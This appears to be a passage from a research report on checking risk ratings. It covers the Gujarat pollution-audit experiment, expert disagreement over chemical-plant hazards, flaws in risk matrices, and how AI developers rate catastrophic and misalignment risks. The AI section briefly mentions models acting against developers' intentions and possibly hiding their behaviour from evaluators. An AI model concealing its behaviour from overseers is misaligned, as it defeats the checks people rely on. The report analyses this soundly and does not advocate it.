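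Auditors had also placed 73% of the plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Bunching alone does not prove false reporting, because factories might spend just enough on filters to pass, or the government might have set the limit at a level most plants could narrowly meet. The colleges' readings did not bunch, however, as they would have in either case.

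The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors who write down a standard figure just below the limit hide the cleanest plants as well as the dirtiest, so their reports are a poor guide even to which plants pollute more.

Across eight air and water pollutants, auditors reported 84.5% of readings as within the limit, compared with 55.7% in the repeat measurements. Factories may have caused some of this gap by running their filters only for the audit, since they knew when the auditor was coming but not when the colleges would repeat the measurements. However, emissions fluctuate too much for so many plants to get readings just below the limit this way.

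### The experiment

The sample was all 473 plants that needed an audit from a private firm in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the ordinary one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
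- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

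The accuracy score averaged the differences across pollutants, so an overestimate for one pollutant could cancel out an underestimate for another. The score therefore penalised bias more than noise. This suited Gujarat, where the main problem was that auditors under-reported pollution.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second, so the researchers could compare how the same firm reported when the plant paid it and when the plant did not.

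### Effects on the reports

The table shows the main results. The researchers expressed readings in standard deviations (SD) so they could combine pollutants measured in different units. The margins are 95% confidence intervals based on the study's standard errors.

| Measure | Ordinary system | New system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit: auditors' share minus colleges' share | 28.8 points | 5.4 points | −23.4 (±7.6) |
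| Readings at 75% to 100% of the limit: auditors' share minus colleges' share | 27.0 points | 8.5 points | −18.5 (±6.7) |
| Auditors' average reading minus colleges' | −0.30 SD | −0.09 SD | +0.21 (±0.14) |
| Average pollution about six months after the last audits | 0.08 SD | −0.14 SD | −0.21 (±0.19) |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, but auditors under the new system still reported 39% of plants as just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements.

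Audit firms that worked under both systems reported a smaller share of readings within the limit at plants in the new system, by 18 percentage points, so the improvement did not come from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. The same comparison is less conclusive for the average size of the error, with an estimated improvement of 0.15 standard deviations and a margin of error of 0.19.

The sample had two weaknesses. When choosing ordinary-system plants for repeat measurement, the researchers gave priority to those whose auditors also worked under the new system, so the choice was not entirely random. Roughly three in ten plants also filed no audit in a given year, and the dirtiest may have been especially likely not to file. When the researchers reweighted the results to resemble the full set of plants, the fall in false compliance shrank from 23 points to a still large 19.

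### Effects on pollution

The new system also led factories to pollute less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network J-PAL, reports a 28% reduction. Most of it was in water pollution, and the study found no clear change in air pollution.

The size of the reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants that stayed under the ordinary audit system. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping these readings because the plants had records of violations and their other samples were also bad.

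The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Pollution can fall a lot without more readings meeting the limit if the dirtiest plants are far above it. One of the pollutants, biochemical oxygen demand, measures how much oxygen waste water will take from a river. The limit was 30 milligrams per litre, but plants whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere averaged 191. A reduction of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, leaving the average far above the limit.

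The dirtiest plants also risked the most severe penalties if auditors reported honestly. The Board threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, compared with fewer than 10% of cases where they found it below one and a half times the limit. Better information therefore seems to have changed behaviour mainly where it was likely to lead to a severe penalty.

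The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

### Which change did the work

Every plant in the new system received all the changes together, so comparing the two groups cannot show how much each change contributed. Testing the changes separately would have required more groups, and there were too few plants for that.

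The researchers also doubted that any one of the changes would work alone. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could collect a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some checking. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, the fee would not cover the laboratory work.

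Auditors reported more pollution at plants in the new system from the beginning, so the first three changes had some effect before pay depended on accuracy. Reported pollution at these plants then fell over the first year and rose by 0.26 standard deviations (±0.18) when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues attribute the rise to the new pay, but they had also used the first year's readings to show each auditor how they would measure accuracy. This feedback could have made auditors more careful even without a bonus.

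There is also tentative evidence that checking alone improves accuracy. When the colleges began visiting plants under the ordinary system, audit firms became more accurate at these plants if one of their clients had recently been checked, even though the plants still chose and paid the firms.

Research on other kinds of review also suggests that payment and selection matter, though the studies are observational. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared ratings of the same companies by two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang, also in 2011, compared two teams that judged complex bundles of debt at a single agency, and found that the internal surveillance team was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued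 the ratings. Selling other services can create a similar conflict. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a proposal for auditing AI systems, cites a finding that financial auditors did worse work when clients showed interest in buying non-audit services from them later.

Higher pay alone may do little. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) studied purchasing at hospitals in Buenos Aires and found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

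Gujarat's ordinary system already limited an audit firm to three years with the same plant. This rotation did not prevent widespread false reporting, because a factory that had to change auditors could choose another lenient one. Rotation might work better if someone other than the client chose the successor. But frequent changes also have a drawback in complex work such as financial auditing, where a new auditor has to learn the client's books.

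### What Gujarat and India adopted

The Board's leaders approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and repeat measurements in 2012, but they needed the High Court's consent and did not introduce the scheme until 2015. The Board's software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that auditors would also "have their work double-checked for accuracy". In 2019, however, 3ie reported that officials were still reviewing the reports themselves and that nobody was repeating the measurements on site.

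Gujarat had therefore adopted a combination that the experiment never tested. The researchers' reasoning implies that an auditor with a guaranteed fee can still save money by skipping measurements if nobody will repeat them. The pollution boards of two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme but did not change their rules.

India has since created a national scheme through the Environment Audit Rules, issued in August 2025 (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). The rules require auditors to be assigned at random but leave fees to later guidelines. An auditor's listed duties also include audits assigned by a project's owner, and the rules leave unclear how this fits with random assignment. The agency in charge must monitor auditors' performance, but its listed duties do not include repeating their measurements.

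In January 2026, India's government decided to let private auditors visit factories and verify their compliance. Environmentalists worried that this would give industry free rein, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian govt amends environmental guidelines to slash industrial red tape*. In March, the government made the National Productivity Council the designated agency for environment audits, according to the council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. In June, the council had not yet opened applications for auditors, but the environment minister was already describing the audits as mandatory, Asianet Newsable's *Govt rolls out third-party environmental audits to curb illegal mining* reported.

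### Checking reviewers when nobody can measure the risk

The colleges could check Gujarat's auditors by measuring the same emissions with the same methods a few days later. Nobody can measure the chance of a rare disaster this way. A second reviewer can re-rate the risk, but paying the first reviewer to match the second would reward the first for guessing the second's rating. If both tend to rate risks too low, the payment would reinforce that bias.

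Random assignment and fixed fees don't require anyone to know the true risk, so organisations could use them for almost any rating. The same is true of limits on reviewers' financial interests, such as the recommendation in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that lead auditors hold no shares in the AI company they audit. These measures remove a reason to be lenient, but they don't reward careful work, and the Gujarat experiment doesn't show how well they work when nobody repeats the reviewers' measurements.

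Bunching is also harder to interpret in a risk register. If unusually many risks score just below the level that requires an action plan, staff may have lowered their ratings to avoid the extra work, or they may have added controls until each risk was just low enough. In Gujarat, repeat measurements could distinguish false reports from real efforts to meet the limit.

A bank can still repeat the factual parts of a review, for example by having a second auditor pull the same payment records. This would expose a first auditor who never looked at the records, but not one who checked them properly and then misjudged how likely a mistaken payment was.

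## Experts rating the same hazard without agreed definitions

Researchers cannot measure the chance of a chemical accident the way Gujarat's colleges measured smoke, but they can ask several expert teams to assess the same plant and compare their answers. If experts with nothing to gain can disagree by a factor of a thousand, a company's rating can differ from a reviewer's by that much even when neither is biased.

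### Seven teams at one ammonia plant

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes ASSURANCE, a European project that ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams assessed a plant that stored ammonia, a toxic gas, for a fertiliser factory. The plant had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten 100-tonne pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and stations where ships and trucks unloaded. The teams came from research institutes, a university, a consultancy and the British safety regulator. They read the same documents, visited the site once and shared the answers to their questions.

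Each team listed the accidents that could harm people outside the plant, then estimated how often each accident would happen and how far the gas would spread. All the teams identified the most important accidents. But they meant different things by labels such as "likely event" and "catastrophic event", and several teams redefined their categories for each new project.

The organisers had every team analyse the same list of accidents so that the numbers could be compared. Of the six teams that estimated frequencies, two relied only on published failure rates for pipes, tanks and other equipment, while four also modelled how failures at this plant might combine. The six teams' estimates for the same accident differed by a factor of between 12 and 25,000, depending on the accident.

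The six teams agreed much more closely on the order of the accidents by likelihood. Four named the breaking of a ship's unloading arm as the most likely, and all six named the rupture of a road tanker as the least likely. The seventh team ranked the tanker rupture among the most likely. It had counted how many independent failures each accident required at the same time, without judging how probable each failure was, and a single failure could rupture a tanker.

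### Where the differences came from

The organisers noticed that the teams had made different assumptions. For one 10-inch pipe, the assumed length ranged from 10 to 900 metres, and some teams assumed it was in use all year while another assumed 20 hours. The organisers therefore fixed the length of each pipe, its hours of use and the number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated their estimates. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest, before and after this change.

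| Accident | First estimates | With common inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure of a ship's unloading arm | 1,400 | 620 |
| Failure of a truck's unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 26 | 33 |
| Rupture of a road tanker | 150 | 3,100 |

Common inputs nearly eliminated the disagreement about the 10-inch pipe but did little to reduce it for the unloading arms and tanks. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining differences as mostly between a factor of 10 and 100, with the truck's arm as the exception. In their figures, the ship's arm, the rupture of a ship's tank (a ratio of about 250) and the road tanker are also exceptions. For the road tanker, one team's new estimate was more than 600 times its old one. Across all eleven accidents, the median ratio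 fell from about 150 to 44.

For the truck's arm, one team expected a failure about once in 480 years, while the lowest estimate was once in almost 7 million years. The team with the high estimate considered four causes, including a truck moving off by accident and a badly connected flange. Failure records existed only for the arm itself breaking, so the team guessed how often the other causes would occur, and those guesses made up most of its total. Lauridsen and colleagues call this estimate exceptionally pessimistic, and without it the highest estimate would be 40 times the lowest. But a truck moving off during unloading is a plausible accident, and an estimate that leaves it out could be too low.

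The teams also disagreed about how far the gas would spread, often because they defined the accident differently. Some took the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all its contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the surrounding concrete wall held, and one team assumed that 40% of the roof broke. Their estimates of how far a dangerous concentration would reach ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres. For a ruptured ship's tank, the main problem was that the teams didn't know how much of the ammonia would evaporate instead of dissolving in the water. They assumed anything from 8% to 60%, and their estimated distances ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

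No calculation fully separates the disagreement due to definitions, data and models, so Lauridsen and colleagues ranked the causes by judgement. They put the definition of the accident first, ahead of both the failure rates for tanks and unloading arms and the choice of gas dispersion model. They ranked differences between the computer programs below these.

These differences would affect planning decisions. If a planner wanted no homes where the risk of being killed by an accident at the plant exceeded 1 in 100,000 a year, one team's figures would rule out homes within an average of 125 metres of the plant. Another's would rule them out within 1,310 metres, an area more than 100 times as large. The disagreement did not affect whether the plant exceeded the Dutch limit on risk to the surrounding population. The organisers had invented a dense population around the plant, and every team that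 calculated the risk to it found it above the limit. At a frequency of once in 100,000 years, the limit allowed an accident affecting 10 people, and the teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000.

### An earlier exercise, and one that tested reviewers

An earlier European exercise, described in 1987 by the JRC, the European Commission's research service, also compared independent studies of a single plant. The plant was similar to the one in ASSURANCE, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. A consultancy and a Dutch ministry were to run the same software separately, to distinguish differences between teams from differences between methods. Lauridsen and colleagues say that analysts using the same program have often obtained significantly different results, so prescribing the software does not remove the analyst's judgement.

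Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, reviewed ASSURANCE, the earlier exercise and a later one. Estimates in these exercises commonly differed by a factor of more than 1,000, and some differed by a factor of a million. Rae and colleagues conclude that such estimates cannot be relied on to be accurate. When two estimates of one frequency differ by a factor of 1,000, at least one must be wrong by a factor of more than 30, whatever the true value is.

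Experts also tend to understate their uncertainty. In a 1986 exercise on the reliability of technical systems, which Lauridsen and colleagues cite, individual teams gave error margins much narrower than the differences between the teams' estimates.

The later exercise comes closest to independent review as companies experience it. In *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment*, Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini (2007) asked specialists from nine countries, many of them from regulators, to act as inspectors. The specialists reviewed a risk analysis instead of producing their own from scratch. It was based on one that a Hungarian food company had submitted for its sulphur dioxide and ethanol stores. They could add or remove accidents and replace the company's figures with their own.

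The reviewers mostly rated the sulphur dioxide risks higher than the company had. In the original analysis, one of the two largest risks was the complete rupture of a rail tank wagon in a collision with another tank. But a complete rupture while staff were changing wagons was estimated to happen once in 10 billion years, which made it negligible. Four reviewers chose frequencies between 100 and a million times higher. The consultant who had supplied the company's figures objected that some of the reviewers' frequencies were unrealistic and unsupported by existing data. The reviewers lacked good databases to check the company's figures against.

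Fabbri and colleagues found that the reviewers differed from one another about as much as the teams in the earlier exercises, who had no figures to start from. This is surprising, because the reviewers had all seen the company's figures before choosing their own. Most thought the company's figures were too low, which is some evidence that the company was optimistic, but they disagreed about what the figures should be.

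Most reviewers also accepted the company's assumption that its staff would stop a leak within 20 minutes if the gas sensors worked and 30 minutes if they did not. They concentrated on failure rates and on how poisonous the gas is. When the organisers recalculated one leak with delays of 40, 60 and 120 minutes, the risk rose substantially.

### When each unit chooses its own words

The engineers in these exercises at least expressed their estimates in events per year. Many organisations ask their departments to describe their main risks in free text and rate them on whatever scale each department already uses. A central risk office then converts the ratings to a common colour scale for the board.

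A hypothetical manufacturer has three factories. The first lists "cloud outage" as likely, the second gives "loss of ordering system" a 3 out of 5, and the third rates "IT resilience" as moderate. The risk office first has to decide whether these are three risks or one. It then has to convert the ratings to a common scale, but factories may use the same word differently. At the first factory, "likely" might mean at least once a year. At another, it might mean more likely than not within the site's 20-year life, which requires only a 3.4% chance each year. If the office turns every "likely" into red, the board will see the two ratings as equal.

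Impact ratings have the same problem. A loss of £1 million could close a small factory but be routine for a large one, so each can reasonably give it a different score. The Defense Department's ratings had this defect because it made them relative to its own risky projects. Each unit's scale may work well for the people who use it, but its ratings can be misleading when compared with another unit's.

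Adding up the ratings can also hide risks that the units share. Suppose each factory has a 10% chance a year of a £1 million loss from a computer failure, and the office records three yellow ratings. The chance of all three failures in one year is 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if they are independent, but could be as high as 10% if the factories depend on the same supplier. The average yearly loss is £300,000 in both cases, so even a total in pounds would not show the difference. Someone has to read the risk descriptions to find out that the factories share a supplier.

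The number of entries means little either, because one manager may record a problem as a single red risk while another splits it into five green ones.

In ASSURANCE, the teams defined their consequence categories in quite different ways, such as by the rate of release, the total released or the distance affected, yet the categories correlated very well. A reviewer can therefore learn something from the order in which a unit ranks its risks, even without knowing what its scores mean.

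### How readers understand probability words

Defining the words is the obvious solution, but it matters where readers find the definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses a fixed scale of probability words, in which "very likely" means a probability above 90%. David Budescu and colleagues tested how the public understood these words in 25 samples from 24 countries, using 17 languages.

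Researchers randomly divided participants into two groups, according to a summary published by the IPCC (2016). One group read sentences from the panel's report and had a table defining the probability terms. The other read the same sentences with the range printed beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The first group gave probabilities much closer to 50% than the scientists had intended. The second group came closer to the official meanings and distinguished better between one term and the next.

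Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the improvement was largest for the most extreme words, for which the numbers doubled the share of answers that fitted the definitions. These words matter most in a risk register, because a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 30% will badly misjudge the chance of a rare disaster.

Verma, Howgego and Padma of the news site SciDev.Net reported that only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the definitions, even when they could see the numbers. Budescu suggested that some participants had let their own opinions about climate change influence their answers. Managers' opinions of their own projects may similarly influence how they interpret what they read about them.

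The experiment shows that a definition in an appendix is not enough, since the group without printed numbers also had the definitions. It tested readers, so it does not show that numbers would help people choose ratings more accurately.

### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

Many organisations combine likelihood and impact in a risk matrix, a grid in which each cell has a colour or priority. Norwegian oil industry standards recommend matrices for most of their examples of risk analysis, according to the petroleum engineering magazine JPT. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed that a matrix can put risks in the wrong order even when everyone agrees on the definitions and every estimate is correct.

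In the simplest risk matrix, likelihood and impact both run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5. A risk is red if both values are above 0.5, yellow if one is, and green if neither is. A risk with a likelihood and an impact of 0.51 is therefore red, while one with a likelihood of 0.49 and an impact of 1.0 is yellow. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives the average loss, which is 0.26 for the red risk and 0.49 for the yellow one. The matrix ranks the red risk higher even though its average loss is about half as large.

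The gap would be even wider for an organisation that especially fears disasters and so gives impact more weight than average loss does, because the yellow risk has the higher impact. A finer grid makes the errors smaller but cannot eliminate them, because its cells are still rectangles and lines of equal average loss are curves. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats another of Cox's examples, in which an American military standard produces a similar reversal for fuel leaks.

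Matrices do worst when likely risks tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe. In that case, ranking risks at random can be better than using the matrix, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains in an account of Cox's argument. Suppose the likelihood and impact of every risk add up to 0.75. A risk of 0.6 and 0.15 is yellow, with an average loss of 0.09. A risk of 0.4 and 0.35 is green, with an average loss of 0.14. The same happens all along this line:

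- If either value is above 0.5, the other is below 0.25 and their product is below 0.125, so every yellow risk has an average loss below 0.125.
- If neither value is above 0.5, both are at least 0.25 and their product is at least 0.125, so every green risk has an average loss of at least 0.125.

The matrix ranks the two colours in the wrong order. Real registers are rarely so regular, but many mix frequent minor problems with rare serious ones.

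Defenders of matrices value them mainly as an aid to discussion. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) argues that they keep a workshop focused, bring some consistency to priorities and direct attention to the largest risks, and that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. He accepts that inexperienced or biased users can get misleading results. ASSURANCE partly supports this defence. The teams used matrices to discard minor accidents but kept very unlikely ones if the consequences were severe enough, and no team discarded an important accident. However, screening out minor accidents is much easier than deciding which of two serious risks to deal with first. Cox noted that hardly any rigorous research had tested whether matrices improve decisions, so the benefits Talbot describes are also unproven.

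### Numbers, categories, examples and arguments

The easiest remedy is to attach numbers to the ratings, such as defining "likely" as more than once a year. Budescu's experiment indicates that this helps readers. Definitions also seem to help raters, since the gap between countries' own epidemic scores and visiting experts' scores narrowed after WHO introduced more clearly defined levels. But definitions were not enough in the ASSURANCE project, where every frequency was in events per year and the teams still disagreed enormously when failure records were missing.

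Shared categories of events solve a different problem, which is deciding whether two entries describe the same thing. The Basel Committee sorts banks' operational losses into seven types, including internal fraud, external fraud, damage to physical assets, and errors in carrying out transactions. If a clerk sends a payment twice, the loss counts as a transaction error if it was a mistake and as internal fraud if the clerk did it to steal money. A bank that uses the same categories for its risk register and its loss records can check whether the departments that gave transaction errors a low rating had few of them. Shared categories do not make the ratings accurate by themselves.

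With worked reference cases, every unit rates the same few described risks before rating its own. If one factory gives a described boiler failure a 4 and another gives it a 2, the risk office learns that their scales differ and roughly by how much. Survey researchers use the same technique, called anchoring vignettes, to compare answers from people who use a scale differently. The technique depends on people rating the described case as they rate their own risks, and a manager may well be stricter about someone else's boiler. The descriptions also have to be precise. ASSURANCE's common list of accidents used the phrase "catastrophic rupture", and experts still took it to mean three different accidents.

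An organisation can go further and prescribe the whole method. In a Dutch exercise described in *Benchmark risk analysis models*, participants analysed an invented plant using five sets of tools, and their results were mostly within a factor of ten of one another. Results differed more where the method was less established. The Netherlands had official handbooks for these calculations, which probably explains much of the agreement. This is evidence that common methods reduce noise, but not that they make estimates more accurate.

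Finally, a unit can replace its score with a written argument that sets out what could happen, why it expects the controls to work and what it has assumed. A reader can then disagree with a particular step. Lauridsen and colleagues recommend stating assumptions clearly for this reason, though they admit that a complete list is difficult to produce. Reviewers may not challenge an assumption even when it is written down. In the exercise by Fabbri and colleagues, most did not challenge the company's stated 20-minute response time. Written arguments also take longer to read, and nobody can add them up, so an organisation with hundreds of risks will still want a score to decide which arguments to read first.

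### Reviewing without a common scale

A reviewer can check a unit's reasoning even if the two have not agreed on a rating scale. Rae and colleagues listed flaws in risk analyses, drawing on published criticism and reviews of real cases. A reviewer can see many of these flaws whatever words the analyst uses. For instance, an analysis may leave out human error or maintenance work, rely on inconsistent assumptions, or predict far fewer failures than the plant has already had. A result that exactly meets an official target is also suspicious.

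They arrange the flaws in levels, starting with missing documentation, because a competent engineer can make some use of a flawed analysis if its methods and data are documented, but nobody can safely use one whose basis is unknown. They based the order on their own judgement of which flaws do the most damage, and they describe it as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

If a factory calls a leak "unlikely", reviewers can also ask how many leaks it has had in the past ten years, how long staff took to stop them and which control would stop the next one. The answers mean the same thing at every factory. The reviewers can then change one assumption at a time and see whether the conclusion changes, as the organisers did with the response time to the sulphur dioxide leak. Nobody needs to know the correct value to do this. If doubling a doubtful figure would make an acceptable risk unacceptable,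 the factory needs better evidence for that figure, such as a timed drill.

Comparisons within a unit are safer than comparisons between units. A reviewer can ask why a unit ranks one risk above another, or why a rating fell when no control had changed. Re-rating the risk on the reviewer's own scale is much less informative, because a unit that rates a risk "moderate" and a reviewer who rates it "high" may expect the same number of accidents.

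## The words and thresholds AI developers use to rate their own risks

Like the factories in the previous example, frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) each choose their own words and scales, but no central office converts their ratings to a common scale. They report mainly on four severe risks: a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, help carry out a cyberattack, act against its developer's intentions (misalignment), or automate AI research, which could make the other dangers grow faster than people can respond.

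Not every company rates all four. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic left out cyberattacks when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, although OpenAI and Google both test for them. A reader comparing the companies' ratings could easily mistake a missing rating for a low one.

### Four rating schemes

Under its Preparedness Framework (April 2025), OpenAI rates models by what they can do. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model has High biological capability if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with High capability,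 but adding them does not lower the capability rating. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular assessment by the Future of Life Institute, recommends ending the leaders' power to override the group. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

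Google DeepMind also rates models by capability. Its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For biological and similar weapons, a model reaches the first level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The company also sets lower alert thresholds to give itself time to prepare. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside the company could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

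Anthropic used to have a similar scheme. Its AI Safety Levels matched each level of capability with required safeguards, and the company committed to pausing if it could not put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July still contains capability thresholds, but the main rating now describes the risk that remains after safeguards. Company experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, normally receive the report after that decision. The report needs their approval only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers would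 pose anyway.

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI set some of its risk thresholds as test scores. With its safeguards switched on, its model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with weapons. This threshold is precise, but it doesn't measure the probability of harm, because a single answer could be anything from a textbook fact to a missing step in making a weapon. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that connects a breached threshold to a decision about release.

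| Developer | What the rating describes | Who decides | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capability before safeguards | Company leaders, advised by an internal group | For the size of the harm, not its probability |
| Google DeepMind | Capability before safeguards | Unclear from outside | None for the probability of harm |
| Anthropic | Risk after safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None for "very low" or "low" |
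| xAI | Behaviour with safeguards on | No procedure linking a breach to release | Shares of test questions |

### One test result under three schemes

Suppose a company asks 200 people with basic scientific training to carry out one step in growing a dangerous virus, using a harmless substitute. Half can use a new model with its safeguards off. Of these, 25 succeed, compared with 10 of those without it, so the model raises the success rate by 15 percentage points.

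OpenAI would have to decide whether help with one step counts as meaningful help in making a weapon. It could say yes as a precaution, and the rating would then be High. It took this precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, although it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold.

Google DeepMind would ask whether the model's help adds expected harm on a severe scale. If its experts thought most novices would still fail at the remaining steps, they could conclude the model had passed the alert threshold but not the critical capability level.

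Anthropic would also consider how much its safeguards reduce the danger. If its filters stop 19 in every 20 such users from getting any help, the average gain falls from 15 percentage points to 0.75. Anthropic could then rate the remaining risk "very low", even if it agreed with OpenAI about what the model can do.

All three ratings could be reasonable. But someone who read "High", "not reached" and "very low" side by side would probably think OpenAI's model was the most dangerous, even though the trial result was identical. Readers can't convert one rating into another without more information. To turn OpenAI's "High" into a rating of remaining risk, for example, they would need to know how well OpenAI's filters work.

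Remaining risk depends on a model's safeguards as well as its capability, as a case from 2026 shows. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible", according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, after discovering that its biological-weapon filters had not been running on the platforms where outside contractors judge its models' answers. The failure lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected 133 million exchanges with about 50,000 contractors. Anthropic searched the exchanges and found no clearly worrying misuse, but it concluded that other, similar failures had become more likely.

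This discovery did not make the models more capable, so a rating of capability before safeguards would not have changed. The February rating of "very low" had also relied on filters that were partly switched off at the time. Verifying whether the filters were running could have revealed this, but challenging the argument probably would not have.

### What Anthropic means by "very low" and "low"

The policy attaches no probabilities to its risk words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does define what the words measure in the case of misalignment. As Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company defines this risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. It divides misalignment into the kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that would show up in a wide range of situations, and unknown kinds that appear only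 in particular circumstances. For each one, it considers three factors:

expected harm = probability that the misalignment exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

An expected harm is more informative than a rating of "low", but very different dangers can have the same expected harm. A 1% chance of 10 million deaths and a 0.01% chance of a billion deaths both come to 100,000 expected deaths, and a government might want to prepare for them differently.

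Anthropic also rates the factors in words, and small differences in how readers interpret them compound when the factors are multiplied. It considers unknown, widespread misalignment "very unlikely" and thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to limit the harm. One reader might take this to mean a 1% chance of misalignment with 30% of the harm getting through, which gives an expected harm of 0.3% of the full catastrophe. Another might take it to mean a 9% chance with half of the harm getting through, which gives 4.5%. The second estimate is 15 times the first, although both readings fit ordinary English and the climate panel's official scale, on which "very unlikely" means less than 10%.

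The rating "very unlikely" combines weaker judgements. The report gives four reasons to doubt that such misalignment exists, and Anthropic thinks two of them make it "unlikely" and the other two "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can together support a stronger conclusion, but these are not independent. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic accepts that many of its claims would fail if its models were better at hiding their behaviour than it believes.

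How a developer defines misalignment also determines what its rating leaves out. Anthropic counts only behaviour that a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles it has written for its models. It does not count honest mistakes or sloppy code. Mowshowitz objects that much of the damage in recent incidents at OpenAI was a side effect of pursuing some other goal. A developer that also counted accidents could reasonably report a higher risk for the same model.

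Anthropic has rated this kind of risk several times since 2025, and it has often needed more than the two words.

| Date | Subject | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | The company's models | Very low |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
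| August 2026 | The company's models, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

The ratings show that the assessed risk rose, but not by how much. Anthropic's April qualification shows that the risk had risen within "very low", but a reader cannot tell whether that rise was larger or smaller than the step to "low" in August. The two words are also easy to confuse. The summary of the June document originally gave the risk as "low", and Anthropic (2026) later corrected it to "very low" to match the detailed section.

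Anthropic attributed the step to "low" to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). As Mowshowitz relates the risk report's reasoning, the individual claims still pointed to "very low", but the company chose "low" because it had become less sure of them. That caution is sensible, but it means that the word combines an estimate with an allowance for doubt. Two companies with the same estimate could therefore publish different words because one is more cautious.

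Thresholds change too. In February, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons required the potential for damage "far beyond" that of Covid-19, as Mowshowitz quotes it. By July, damage comparable to Covid-19 was enough, but the model now had to be able to replace the rare human experts such a project would need. A rating of "not crossed" in August therefore doesn't mean the same thing as one in February. Anthropic also reworded its threshold for automated AI research.

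### Attempts at a common measure

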